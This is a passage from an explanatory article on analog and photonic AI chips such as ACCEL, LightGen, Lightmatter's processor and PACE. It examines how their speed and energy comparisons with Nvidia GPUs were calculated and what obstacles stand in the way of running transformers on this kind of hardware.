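*RePAST* (2022), an earlier simulation, modelled a solver with four-bit crossbars for second-order training. It aimed for 16-bit accuracy, which gives an idea of the precision such training might require. More than 99% of its tests with 1,024 × 1,024 matrices reached that accuracy within 18 rounds.

In robotics, Anatrix reported speed gains of 150% to 500% for motion control and planning, and 200% to 500% for the core steps of 3D reconstruction and mapping. For wireless communication, an evaluation with a 128 × 128 Gram matrix found 20 to 207 times the throughput of digital chips and GPUs, and 27.6 to 61.3 times the energy efficiency. These figures are for "equivalent" throughput and efficiency, and the newspaper does not say whether the AX100 itself solved a matrix of that size.

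### Using drift instead of correcting it

Drift is a source of error in the October 2025 solver, but another Peking University chip uses it to do part of the calculation. Yang Yuchao's team built the chip with the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology and described it in *Science* in July 2026.

Its cells are phase-change memristors, which store a value by switching a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy state that conducts poorly. The glassy state slowly relaxes after programming, so the conductance falls. The fall commonly follows a power law,

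G(t) = G₁t^(−ν)

where G₁ is the conductance after one second. If ν is 0.05, the conductance drops by 11% between 1 and 10 seconds and by another 11% between 10 and 100. A designer who knows this curve can use the cell as a component that changes in a planned way. According to Guangming Daily, the drift is predictable and controllable within a certain time window, and it replaces operations that would otherwise require repeated digital calculations and memory access.

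The chip runs neural dynamical systems, in which a neural network calculates how fast a value is changing and a solver uses that rate to calculate the value a moment later. If a point is at 1.0 and the network gives a speed of 0.5, a step of 0.2 moves it to 1.1. The solver repeats this many times, checks the error and adjusts the step size. Such a system can reconstruct the surface of a brain by moving the points of a simple surface until they follow the folds in a scan.

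One array stores the network's weights as conductances and does the multiplications, while another uses drift. Together they occupy 0.28 square millimetres, and one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that the chip reconstructs a brain surface in under half a second, 50 to 478 times faster than systems based on Nvidia's A100.

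The lead over specialized digital chips is much smaller. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports speed gains of 3.82 to 36.27 times and power reductions of 11.75 to 24.73 times. These ratios show the benefit of analog hardware better than GPU comparisons do, because a chip designed for one task usually beats a general-purpose GPU at it even when both are digital. The title's comparison with the human brain refers to response times of a few milliseconds, not the brain's abilities.

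Yang's chip was also judged by a different standard of accuracy than the equation solver. The researchers measured the distance between the reconstructed surface and a reference surface, and checked whether the mesh was smooth and closed. The position of a point on a brain surface does not need 24 bits of precision, since the scan itself is far less precise.

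## How the speed and energy ratios against GPUs were calculated

Researchers usually compare an experimental chip with a GPU in one of two ways. They either divide the number of operations the chip performs by the time it takes and compare the result with the GPU's rated speed, or run the same task on both and measure the time and energy. The choice makes a large difference. ACCEL is about 29 times faster than Nvidia's A100 by one count of operations, but about 3,600 times faster when each processes a single image.

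### Counting the operations in a glass plate

Researchers calculate the number of multiplications light performs from the size of the matrix that describes the optics, because they can't observe each multiplication directly. *TRON* uses the usual convention, in which multiplying n inputs by a matrix with m rows and n columns counts as 2mn operations, one multiplication and one addition for each entry.

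ACCEL's best-known speed comes from the test with horses, ambulances and wardrobes. That version had two masks of 400 × 400 points in front of 1,024 photodiodes. The total that Chen and colleagues give corresponds to a single matrix linking 160,000 mask points to the photodiodes:

160,000 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 3.28 × 10⁸ operations

ACCEL takes 72 nanoseconds per image, so its speed is

3.28 × 10⁸ / (72 × 10⁻⁹ s) ≈ 4.55 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 4,550 TOPS

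The electronic stage performs only 1,024 × 3 × 2 = 6,144 of these operations, which alone would amount to 0.085 TOPS. Yet it takes nearly all of the 72 nanoseconds, since light crosses the gaps between the masks and the sensor in about one nanosecond.

The calculated speed also depends on the task. For handwritten digits, the mask had 264 × 264 points and the chip scored ten categories one after another, which took 240 nanoseconds. The same calculation gives 595 TOPS for this task, less than a seventh of the headline figure, even though the electronic chip was the same.

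The count is generous in one respect, because the matrix has 164 million entries but training could set only the 320,000 phase shifts of the two masks. The test pictures had 65,536 pixels each, fewer than half the number of points on a mask. A finer mask would raise the TOPS figure even if the chip classified no more pictures correctly.

The count is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out the diffraction between the two masks. Counting the connections from every point on one mask to every point on the other would add 160,000 × 160,000 × 2 = 5.12 × 10¹⁰ operations and raise the calculated speed to about 716,000 TOPS. Leaving out this step is reasonable because two successive matrix multiplications can be combined into one. Chen's team calls its total a minimum.

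Other groups do count such links. *EEG Opto-processor* (2023) describes an optical system that detects epileptic seizures and gives its speed as 1.536 TOPS. The system processes 30 frames per second, so each frame counts as 5.12 × 10¹⁰ operations, the number for two fully linked layers of 160,000 points. The paper also gives a maximum of 293.53 TOPS, assuming the system uses all 1,920 × 1,152 points of its spatial light modulator. That is 14 times as many points and 191 times as many operations, but the system would still process 30 frames per second.

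Describing light with complex numbers can also change the operation count. *Large-scale photonic computing with nonlinear disordered media* (2023) counts a complex multiplication as four real multiplications and two additions, and a complex addition as two real additions. A complex multiply-and-add then counts as eight operations instead of two, which makes the same optics look four times as fast.

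An optical TOPS figure does not mean the same as a GPU's, because most of the optical operations are part of one large matrix whose entries users can't set individually, while a GPU can use its operations for any calculation a programmer chooses. According to *TRON*, such counts are equivalents of multiply-and-add steps, not literal floating-point operations.

### Counting by equal accuracy

Chen's team proposed the LeNet-equivalent operation number to make the comparison fairer. It is the number of operations that LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, needs to match ACCEL's accuracy on the same task.

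LeNet needs 2.17 × 10⁷ operations per image to match ACCEL's 82.0% on the three kinds of photograph. Dividing that number by 72 nanoseconds gives 301 TOPS, and dividing it by ACCEL's 4.38 nanojoules per image gives 4,950 TOPS/W. Both figures are one-fifteenth of those from the matrix count.

At 301 TOPS, ACCEL no longer leads by an order of magnitude in operations per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 156 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS) for 32-bit numbers, about half of ACCEL's figure, and at 312 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, slightly above it. ACCEL still has a large lead in energy efficiency, because the A100 is rated at less than 1 TOPS/W in either format.

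The LeNet-equivalent number has the advantage of depending on what the chip achieves rather than how finely its glass is etched, but it also depends on the choice of reference network. If a more modern network reached 82.0% accuracy with a tenth of the operations, ACCEL's speed by this method would fall to 30 TOPS.

The method also needs a task on which extra operations still improve accuracy. Even small networks score close to the maximum on handwritten digits, so the team used photographs.

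*Large-scale photonic computing with nonlinear disordered media* makes a similar comparison and notes that it is hard to identify which optical operations are useful. The optical system reached 85.76% accuracy, and the digital network trained to reach a similar accuracy had about 333,000 parameters.

### One image at a time

Timing both processors on the same task avoids the problem of counting. Chen's team ran digital networks on an A100 and found that, at ACCEL's accuracy, the GPU took 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules per image. The ratios are:

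- Time: 0.26 ms / 72 ns ≈ 3,600
- Energy: 18.5 mJ / 4.38 nJ ≈ 4.2 million

Each of ACCEL's three rounds takes 24 nanoseconds, or 12 ticks of a 2-nanosecond clock. The researchers measured the parts of a round separately. Resetting the lines takes at most 12.5 nanoseconds, and the circuit's response takes 7.8. Building up a readable voltage difference takes 9.2 nanoseconds in dim light but 2.1 or less in brighter light, so the parts fit into 24 nanoseconds only if there is enough light.

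Some press reports confused the timing ratio with the count of operations. A story republished by Tsinghua University gave ACCEL's speed as 4.6 petaflops and called this 3,000 times faster than the A100. That would put the A100 at 1.5 TFLOPS, about a hundredth of its rated speed.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* also gave the factor as 3,000 before the outlet corrected it to 3.7. The corrected figure probably comes from dividing 4,600 TOPS by 1,248 TOPS, the A100's highest advertised rate for 8-bit integers. The factor of 3,600 compares the time taken to process one image, while 3.7 compares maximum rates of operations.

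The gap between them is large because the GPU was almost idle. If it needed 2.17 × 10⁷ operations for an image and took 0.26 milliseconds, it ran at 0.083 TOPS, or about 0.05% of its 156-TFLOPS peak. At full speed, the arithmetic would have taken 0.14 microseconds. Nearly all the remaining time must have gone to other steps, such as starting the calculation for each layer and moving data.

The energy figures support the same conclusion. Using 18.5 millijoules in 0.26 milliseconds works out to an average of 71 watts, less than a fifth of the A100's rated 400 watts.

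### What a full batch would change

The table shows how ACCEL's lead would shrink if the A100 processed images in batches, assuming 2.17 × 10⁷ operations per image and 400 watts for the batched GPU:

| How the A100 works | Time per image | Energy per image | ACCEL's lead in speed | ACCEL's lead in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time (measured) | 260 µs | 18.5 mJ | 3,600 times | 4.2 million times |
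| In batches, at 10% of peak (calculated) | 1.4 µs | 0.56 mJ | 19 times | 130,000 times |
| In batches, at full peak (calculated) | 0.14 µs | 0.056 mJ | 1.9 times | 13,000 times |

A GPU is unlikely to reach its peak on such a small network, so the last row is the least favourable case for ACCEL. Batching would remove most of ACCEL's lead in images per second, but it would still use thousands of times less energy than the GPU.

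Chen and colleagues reply that a real-time vision system can't fill a batch. A self-driving car, for example, has to react to each picture as it arrives. Even at 1,000 pictures a second, its camera would take a full second to fill a batch of 1,000.

This is a good reason to compare the processors on single images, but it doesn't show that a car needs ACCEL's speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 8 millimetres during the GPU's 0.26 milliseconds. An ordinary camera delivers a new picture about every 33 milliseconds, so it would delay the car's response far more than the GPU would. ACCEL's latency matters more for events that last microseconds.

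The A100 is also a weak baseline for this task. It is a data-centre processor built for large parallel workloads, and few engineers would choose one to sort single pictures into three categories. A small digital chip designed for single images would be a stronger baseline, especially on energy.

### What the energy figure includes

ACCEL's energy use per photograph breaks down as follows:

| Part | Energy |
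|---|---|
| Laser light | 3.4 nJ |
| Control unit | 0.6 nJ |
| Memory for the weights | 0.4 nJ |
| Analog calculation | 0.012 nJ |
| Total | 4.4 nJ |

The analog calculation uses 0.3% of the total energy, while the light accounts for more than three quarters. Chen's team counted all the light from the laser, not just the part that reached the chip, but the figure appears to be the energy of the light rather than the electricity used to produce it. If the laser converted a tenth of its electricity into light, the total would rise to about 35 nanojoules and the energy ratio to the A100 would fall from 4.2 million to about 530,000.

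Without a laser, the total would be about 1 nanojoule, so ACCEL could use less energy than the paper reports if the scene itself were bright enough for the same speed and accuracy.

Counting the light source's power can also lower the reported efficiency of other optical chips. *Metadevices that compute* lists PACE, an integrated photonic accelerator, at 2.38 TOPS/W with its lasers and 4.21 TOPS/W without them.

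ACCEL's total also leaves out the panel that displayed the test pictures, and such panels can use a lot of power. *Metadevices that compute* gives an energy budget of 33.2 watts for another optical classifier, S²NN, and two light modulators account for 22.4 of those watts. If ACCEL's display used 11.2 watts, like one of these modulators, and showed 60 pictures a second, it would use 187 millijoules per picture, ten times as much as the A100 used.

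Leaving out the display is fair when the chip receives light directly from a real scene, but not when it classifies pictures already stored on a computer, because those have to be converted to light before ACCEL can process them. A display would also limit the speed. At 72 nanoseconds each, ACCEL could in principle classify almost 14 million pictures a second, far more than a liquid-crystal panel can show.

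For handwritten digits, adding a digital layer made ACCEL more accurate but lowered its efficiency from 9,490 to 5,880 TOPS/W.

### LightGen's measured speed

Zhang describes LightGen's speed and efficiency as conservative estimates: 3.57 × 10⁴ TOPS and 664 TOPS/W. Lightelligence adds a computing density of 262 TOPS per square millimetre. Dividing the speed by the other two figures gives the power and the area:

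- Power: 35,700 / 664 ≈ 54 watts
- Area: 35,700 / 262 ≈ 136 square millimetres

The density figure covers only the chip, since the area matches the chip's footprint. The energy figure covers equipment outside the chip, such as the laser, the modulator and the camera, which must use most of the power because etched glass and fibres use no electricity. The full set-up takes up much more space than the chip, so its computing density would be far lower.

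Neither Lightelligence nor Zhang explains how the LightGen team counted operations or which of the A100's rated speeds it used. The claim that LightGen is more than 100 times faster requires an A100 speed below 357 TOPS. The A100's ratings of 156 and 312 give ratios of 229 and 114, but its rating of 624 TOPS for 8-bit integers would give a ratio of only 57.

Measurements also support the factor of 100. According to a passage that Zhang quotes from the paper, the gains "corresponded well with" measured reductions in end-to-end time and energy, compared with AI models that produced pictures of comparable quality on an A100. These measurements are stronger evidence than an operation count because they do not depend on how many multiplications someone attributes to the optics.

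The speed ratio depends on which digital model the GPU runs. Stable Diffusion usually runs its network dozens of times to produce one picture, while the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) runs once. If a GPU takes one second for 50 runs and an optical chip produces a picture in 10 milliseconds, the optical chip is 100 times faster. If a digital VAE could produce a picture of the same quality in one run of equal length, it would take 20 milliseconds, and the optical chip would be only twice as fast.

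Batch size also affects the result. A single user cares about how long one picture takes, but a company serving many users can generate pictures in batches. The published summaries of the LightGen tests do not give the batch size, so it is unclear how busy the A100 was.

### Why 5.69 billion TOPS is a ceiling

LightGen's speed is the number of operations per picture multiplied by the number of pictures per second. The optics determine the operations per picture, and the spatial light modulator and camera determine the pictures per second.

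According to Lightelligence, LightGen could theoretically reach 5.69 × 10⁹ TOPS with a faster SLM, about 160,000 times the measured speed. The operations per picture would stay the same, so the system would have to process 160,000 times as many pictures per second. For example, a rate of 60 pictures a second would have to rise to 9.6 million.

In the system described in *EEG Opto-processor*, the SLM runs at 30 frames per second and the camera at 60. A faster SLM alone could at most double the speed, because the camera would then be the limit.

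If the laser's power stayed the same, each exposure would also collect 160,000 times fewer photons. A camera pixel that used to receive 10,000 photons would receive 0.06 on average, so most pixels would record nothing. The system would need a far brighter laser or have to work with much noisier pictures.

This is a particular problem for Shanghai Jiao Tong University's projected gain in energy efficiency. Dividing 5.69 × 10⁹ TOPS by 54 watts gives about 10⁸ TOPS/W, roughly eight orders of magnitude above the A100. The projection is therefore consistent with a system that runs 160,000 times faster without using more power, but a brighter laser and a faster modulator and camera would probably use considerably more.

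### A modelled processor with 1,108 cores

The Peking University team calculated the ratios for its factorization circuit from a modelled processor with 1,108 cores, each containing an array of 256 × 66 cells. The processor would have 18.7 million cells in total, compared with 20 in the largest array the team tested.

The array's shape suggests that each core could handle a table with 32 features in the compact layout, compared with two in the film experiment. Two copies of the table would fill 64 of the 66 columns, leaving two for compensation. An array with 256 rows would have too few rows for all 943 viewers in MovieLens 100k, so the table would have to be split up.

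The team also estimated the GPU's performance, scaling it from the peak capability of Nvidia's H100 rather than timing a factorization on the chip. The ACCEL test, by contrast, measured an A100 that was almost idle. GPUs rarely reach their peak on many small least-squares problems, so a baseline close to the peak would favour the GPU. But a model of an analog processor can miss errors and delays that only appear in a large array, which would favour the analog processor.

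The paper describes the modelled processor as several times faster than the GPU and hundreds of times more energy-efficient. The press figures of 12 and more than 200 are broadly consistent with this, although "several" usually means fewer than 12. A processor that is 12 times faster and uses a 200th of the energy would draw about a seventeenth of the GPU's power, or about 42 watts if the GPU is an H100 running at its rated 700 watts.

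The speed ratio depends on how many cores the designers assume. If 1,108 cores are 12 times as fast as the GPU, about 92 cores would match it, as long as the work divides evenly. Doubling the cores would double the speed ratio but not change the energy needed for each factorization, so the energy ratio is the better guide to the method itself. Neither ratio applies to the October 2025 equation solver.

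### Newer GPUs and lower precision

The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since released much faster GPUs. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (2026) lists the H100 and B200 for 8-bit integers and the B300 for 4-bit floating-point numbers. The table compares these ratings, and the A100's for 16-bit numbers, with the speeds and efficiencies of the two optical chips:

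| GPU and number format | Rated speed (TOPS) | Efficiency (TOPS/W) | ACCEL speed ratio, matrix count | ACCEL efficiency ratio, LeNet-equivalent | LightGen speed ratio | LightGen efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 0.78 | 15 | 6,300 | 114 | 850 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1,750 | 18 | 235 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 8 | 150 |
| B300, 4-bit | 13,500 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 400 | 2.6 | 54 |

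Based on the matrix operations reported for ACCEL, it is about as fast as a B200 and slower than a B300. Both optical chips are still clearly more efficient than the GPUs, but their advantage over the B300 is only about one-sixteenth of their advantage over the A100.

Part of this change comes from the number format, since GPUs can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. The H100 is rated at 989.5 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 3.2 times the A100's rating. If LightGen's measured speed ratio of 100 shrank by the same factor, it would be about 32 against an H100.

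ACCEL's ratio of 3,600 for single images would probably change much less. At full speed, the A100 would need only about 0.05% of its 0.26 milliseconds for arithmetic, so a GPU with more arithmetic units would save little time. Better software could help more, for example by combining several layers into one step so that the GPU starts fewer separate calculations.

The ratios for the factorization circuit already use the H100 as their baseline. With 8-bit integers, the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 and 1.6 times as energy-efficient. If it improved on the H100 by the same factors in factorization, the circuit's speed ratio would fall from 12 to about 5, and its energy ratio from 200 to about 125. The B200's improvement could be smaller, because factorization may need more precision than 8-bit integers provide.

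Precision matters for the optical chips too, since an operation accurate to two bits is less useful than one accurate to eight. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* models a photonic chip that multiplies matrices. With two bits of effective resolution, the best design reaches 3.9 TOPS/W, within the range of the 8-bit GPUs. With four bits it reaches 1.4 TOPS/W, compared with 12.3 for the B300, and with eight bits it reaches 0.025 TOPS/W.

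These figures show that a photonic chip can outperform a GPU or perform far worse, depending on the precision a task requires. They don't apply directly to ACCEL or LightGen, which have fixed masks and a different design.

No standard benchmark for photonic chips settles how to calculate these ratios. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) recommends measuring efficiency from the power the whole system draws, because converters and memory can cancel out the advantage of the optics. *Metadevices that compute* calls for comparing chips on the same task at the same accuracy, counting operations the same way, and including the same equipment in energy measurements.

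ACCEL's timed test meets the condition of equal task and accuracy, and it does not need an operation count. It covers one image at a time and leaves out the display. The other headline figures rest on different conditions:

| Result | Measured or modelled | Task | Baseline | Batch size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL: 3,600 times faster | Measured | Sorting photographs into three categories | A100 at equal accuracy | 1 | Time after the picture reaches the chip |
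| ACCEL: 4.2 million times less energy | Measured | Same | A100 at equal accuracy | 1 | Laser light, memory, control and analog circuit, but not the display |
| ACCEL: 4,550 TOPS | Calculated from the measured time | Same | The A100's rated 156 TFLOPS gives a ratio of 29 | Not applicable | Almost entirely optical operations |
| LightGen: over 100 times faster and more efficient | Measured | Generating and altering pictures | Digital image models on an A100 | Not stated | The end-to-end system |
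| LightGen: 5.69 × 10⁹ TOPS | Theoretical | No specific task | About seven orders of magnitude above the A100 | Not applicable | The same optics with a much faster SLM |
| Factorization circuit: 12 times faster, over 200 times less energy | Modelled | Non-negative matrix factorization | H100, scaled from its peak capability | Not stated | A processor with 1,108 cores |

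## What it would take to run large AI models on such chips

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can require billions of stored weights. Most of these models are transformers, as are many video generators. To run a transformer, analog hardware would need far more weights than ACCEL has and a way to change them, which LightGen's etched glass lacks. It would also have to multiply matrices that depend on the input, apply nonlinear functions, store intermediate results and stay accurate through dozens of layers.

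### Billions of weights

A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights is small by current standards. The RRAM cells in Peking University's equation solver hold three bits each, so the model would need three cells per weight, or 21 billion cells. That is about 1,100 times as many as in the 1,108-core processor that the university's researchers modelled for factorization, and a billion times as many as in the largest array they built for it.

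A smaller chip can load the weights in portions. The photonic processor from the US company Lightmatter holds 65,536 weights at once, so it would need about 107,000 loads to run the model. This brings back the traffic between memory and processor that analog computing is supposed to reduce. If the memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, about as fast as an A100's, loading 7 gigabytes takes 3.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about 14 billion operations, which Lightmatter's processor could do in 0.2 milliseconds at its peak speed, so faster optics would hardly reduce the total time.

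Batching also helps here, since one load can serve many users. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* acknowledges that moving data would still limit the efficiency of the whole system even if the computing units used almost no energy.

### Matrices that depend on the input

Training fixes most of a transformer's matrices, but the model calculates others from the text it is reading. It turns each token into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. In "The dog slept because it was tired", the model scores each earlier word by multiplying the query for "it" by that word's key, number by number, and adding the results. If the query is (1, 2), the key for "dog" is (1, 2) and the key for "slept" is (3, 0), the scores are 5 and 3. A function called softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12%, and the model adds those shares of the values for "dog" and "slept" together.

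This operation is called attention, and its formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The example leaves out the division by √d, which keeps the scores from growing with d.

An etched mask can't hold K or V, because neither exists until the text arrives. A crossbar could store them as conductances, but it would have to program new cells for every token. The factorization circuit already reprograms its cells in every half-cycle, and the Peking University team estimates that programming takes 54% of its modelled processor's time.

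Some photonic designs avoid slow cells by using light modulators for both matrices. *DxPTA* (2026), which compares photonic designs for transformers, ranks Lightening-Transformer as the most advanced because both of its inputs can change during operation.

### Nonlinear steps and memory

Each layer of a transformer contains several nonlinear steps, including softmax. ACCEL has a single optical-to-electronic nonlinear step, at its photodiodes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have built a chip that performs nonlinear functions with light. Liang Feng, the senior author, told Penn Engineering that the aim was to do this in photonics for the first time. The processors that have run standard networks instead detect the light after a multiplication, calculate the nonlinear function electronically and write the result onto new light.

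Electronics also have to provide the memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. If it has 32 layers, and each key and each value contains 4,096 numbers, every token adds 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers. At two bytes per number, a text of 10,000 tokens takes up about 5 gigabytes.

### Precision over many layers

An image classifier can tolerate errors that don't change which class scores highest. In a transformer, each layer passes its errors to the next, and a wrongly chosen token becomes part of the input used to generate later tokens. If each of 100 layers added an independent random error of 1%, and later layers neither amplified nor reduced it, the total error would typically be about 10%. If all the errors pointed in the same direction, the total would be 100%.

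Greater precision takes more energy. If shot noise is the only source of error, halving the error requires four times as many photons, so each additional bit of precision quadruples the light needed. Going from four bits to eight would take 256 times as much light. Lightmatter therefore sees the shift of AI models towards 4-bit numbers as an opportunity for photonics, although GPUs also become faster and more efficient with shorter numbers.

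Another way to manage with imprecise hardware is to calculate with remainders. Mannocci and colleagues explain that every whole number from 0 to 29 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 6 and by 5. To multiply 4 by 7, one circuit multiplies their remainders after division by 6 (4 and 1) and gets 4. Another multiplies their remainders after division by 5 (4 and 2) and gets 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. The only number in the range with remainders 4 and 3 is 28. The converters only have to handle small numbers, but a small error in a remainder can cause a large error in the answer. If the 3 came out as a 4, the answer would be 4 instead of 28.

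### The cost of conversion

Converting numbers between digital and analog form is worthwhile only if the chip does enough work with each converted number. Multiplying a vector by an N × N matrix takes N² multiplications. If the weights are already in place, it needs only 2N conversions, one for each input and output. That works out to 8 multiplications per conversion for a 16 × 16 matrix and 64 for a 128 × 128 matrix.

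If the weights need converting too, there are far fewer multiplications per conversion. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 weights, so a single input vector would require slightly more conversions than multiplications, while 128 input vectors would allow about 43 multiplications per conversion. Similarly, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of transformers on optical hardware that found energy savings mainly with large models and large batches. ACCEL's largest ratios came from single images, but an optical transformer would need large batches to be efficient, and GPUs also perform best with large batches.

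In the Peking University team's model of its factorization processor, ADCs and DACs use 92% of the power. Halving their power would cut total consumption by 46%, while eliminating the power used by everything else would cut it by only 8%.

Amdahl's law gives the corresponding limit for speed. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

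S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If an analog chip speeds up 90 seconds of a 100-second job by a factor of 1,000, those 90 seconds shrink to 0.09, but the other 10 remain. The job then takes 10.09 seconds, which is about 10 times faster. If the chip can speed up only half of the job, the whole job runs about twice as fast. Programming takes 54% of the factorization processor's time, so making everything else instantaneous would make it about 1.9 times faster.

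Sun Zhong has said that his group's chip does only matrix computations and would work alongside GPUs. In a language model, the GPU or another digital processor would still compute softmax, manage memory and schedule operations. The gain for the whole model would therefore depend on how much of its running time goes to matrix work the analog chip can take over, and on how long it takes to move data to and from that chip.

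### Speed against complexity

The LightGen group describes this problem as a trade-off between speed and complexity. According to Sun and colleagues, a chip that does its main calculation with light can approach the physical speed limit, but complex tasks also need nonlinear functions, programmability, larger systems and low noise. Electronics can supply these, but the conversion, sampling and control involved add delay and use more power.

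*Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes a choice between building larger optical engines for linear operations and building deep networks that stay optical from end to end. LightGen takes the second approach. Sun and colleagues present it as a sign that all-optical chips can do more than speed up individual operations. It generates detailed pictures, but its layers are fixed, so it gains complexity by giving up programmability.

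SUANPAN, a Tsinghua University system named after the Chinese abacus, uses light beams that don't interact. Tsinghua University's *Progress in General-Purpose Linear Optical Computing* (2026) explains that the beams do interact in most optical computers, which makes it hard to build a system that is both large and freely programmable. In *SUANPAN* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues paired each of 64 tiny lasers with its own detector and connected the detectors so that their currents add up.

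To multiply 60 by 5, the system represents 60 by switching lasers on for 60% of each period. In binary, 5 is 101 (one 4, no 2 and one 1), so the system uses the lasers for 4 and 1 and leaves the laser for 2 off. The detectors have sensitivities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so their total current represents 60 × 4 + 60 × 1 = 300. Digital switching replaces the DACs, and a single ADC reads the total. Both numbers can change from one multiplication to the next, as attention requires, though Yang's team did not test a transformer.

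SUANPAN computed random vector products with a fidelity of more than 98%. A single-layer network running on it classified 88.08% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly, compared with 90.12% on a computer. A two-layer network was more accurate than the single-layer one on the computer but less accurate on SUANPAN. The researchers tested the two-layer network on only 100 pictures and suspect that their detectors had deteriorated after three months of use.

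The system is flexible but very slow. One multiplication takes 7.59 microseconds, mostly because the detectors respond slowly, and the whole system performs 1.05 million operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The lasers and detectors use about 2.5 milliwatts per pair, or 0.16 watts in total. At that power, the system performs roughly 120,000 times fewer operations per joule than an A100 is rated for. Much of the light is wasted because each beam makes a spot about 200 micrometres in radius on a detector channel only 10 micrometres long.

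Yang and colleagues project more than 1,000 TOPS per square centimetre for 1-bit numbers if the pairs shrink below 10 micrometres and run faster than 1 gigahertz. At 10 micrometres, a square centimetre would hold a million pairs. Each signed 8-bit number takes 16 pairs, so the same area would hold 62,500 such numbers, about as many as Lightmatter's processor holds now.

### Two photonic processors from industry

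The strongest evidence that photonics can run standard neural networks comes from Lightmatter. *Nature* published papers on its processor and on PACE, a processor from Lightelligence, together in April 2025. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita et al., 2025) describes PACE. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua et al., 2026) compares the two processors, and its five authors all work for Lightelligence.

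| | Lightmatter | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Optical matrices | Four of 128 × 128 | One of 64 × 64 |
| Tasks | Image classification and segmentation, language processing, Atari games | Optimization problems |
| Reported accuracy | 97.8% of the 32-bit digital result for ResNet-18 on small photographs | 7.61 bits on average |
| Speed | 65.5 TOPS | About 8.2 TOPS (calculated) |
| Power | 78 W electrical and 1.6 W optical | About 3.4 W (calculated) |
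| Efficiency | 0.82 TOPS/W | 2.38 TOPS/W |

The calculated figures for PACE assume that it uses its whole matrix a billion times a second and reaches the efficiency listed in *Metadevices that compute*. That efficiency figure accounts for the power used by the lasers.

Lightmatter's processor ran ResNet, a widely used image classifier, and BERT, a transformer that analyses text. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists text generation with NanoGPT, a small language model, using a collection of Shakespeare's writing. The company did not retrain the models for the hardware. At 97.8% of digital accuracy, the more accurate the digital classifier is, the larger the proportional increase in errors. If the digital version classifies 95% of pictures correctly, the photonic one classifies about 92.9% correctly, so the error rate rises from 5% to 7.1%.

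Two techniques made this precision possible. The first is a number format that gives each block of numbers its own scale. Suppose one block contains 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and another contains 10, 20 and 40. If both blocks shared one scale, an 8-bit converter would round the small numbers to zero. Dividing each block by its largest value gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in both cases, and digital electronics restore the scale afterwards.

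The second is amplification before the ADC. A sum of 128 products can be as large as 128, so a converter covering −128 to 128 in 256 steps can only distinguish whole numbers and would read 0.4 as zero. Amplified eight times, the signal becomes 3.2, which the converter reads as 3, and dividing by eight gives 0.375. But any sum above 16 now exceeds the converter's range, so the designers have to choose the amplification carefully.

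Lightmatter showed that a photonic processor can have changeable weights, run unmodified networks and take instructions from standard AI software, but this flexibility reduced its efficiency. At 0.82 TOPS/W, the processor is about level with the A100's 0.78 for 16-bit numbers and below the H100's 1.4. ACCEL reaches 4,950 TOPS/W even by the conservative LeNet-equivalent count, about 6,000 times Lightmatter's figure, but it cannot run any of these models.

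Some of the overhead comes from keeping the optics stable. Temperature affects photonic components, and Lightmatter uses dedicated circuits to control each of roughly one million elements (elsewhere it reports more than 200,000 components). The electronics probably limit speed as well. A matrix-vector product takes 200 picoseconds, but at 65.5 TOPS, each of the four 128 × 128 matrices completes one product every 2 nanoseconds, which is ten times as long.

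PACE solves a different kind of problem, such as max-cut, where the aim is to divide people into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite sides. To search for an answer, it encodes a list of 64 zeros and ones as dark and bright light, multiplies it by a matrix and compares each result with a threshold to produce a new list. PACE sends this list through the optics again, repeating the process until the list stops changing (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*).

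Such a search can't use large batches, because each step needs the result of the one before. Low latency is therefore an advantage, and some noise helps the search escape from poor answers. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem, a closely related kind, in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. One cycle takes at least three nanoseconds, so the five-nanosecond figure probably refers to a single step rather than a whole search. Liu and colleagues put the lead over commercial GPUs at two orders of magnitude.

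PACE's inputs are single bits, so these results are little evidence of how well it would run language models. Lightelligence has since built Tianshu, a card with a 128 × 128 matrix. The company's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) states that Tianshu has run complex commercial models and had lower latency than commercial GPUs "in specific algorithms", but does not name the models or the algorithms.

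A small optical processor can work with standard software. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was connected to PyTorch, a common AI programming tool, and fitted into a standard server rack. Its optical crossbar has nine inputs and three outputs, or 27 weights.

### A small transformer in September 2026

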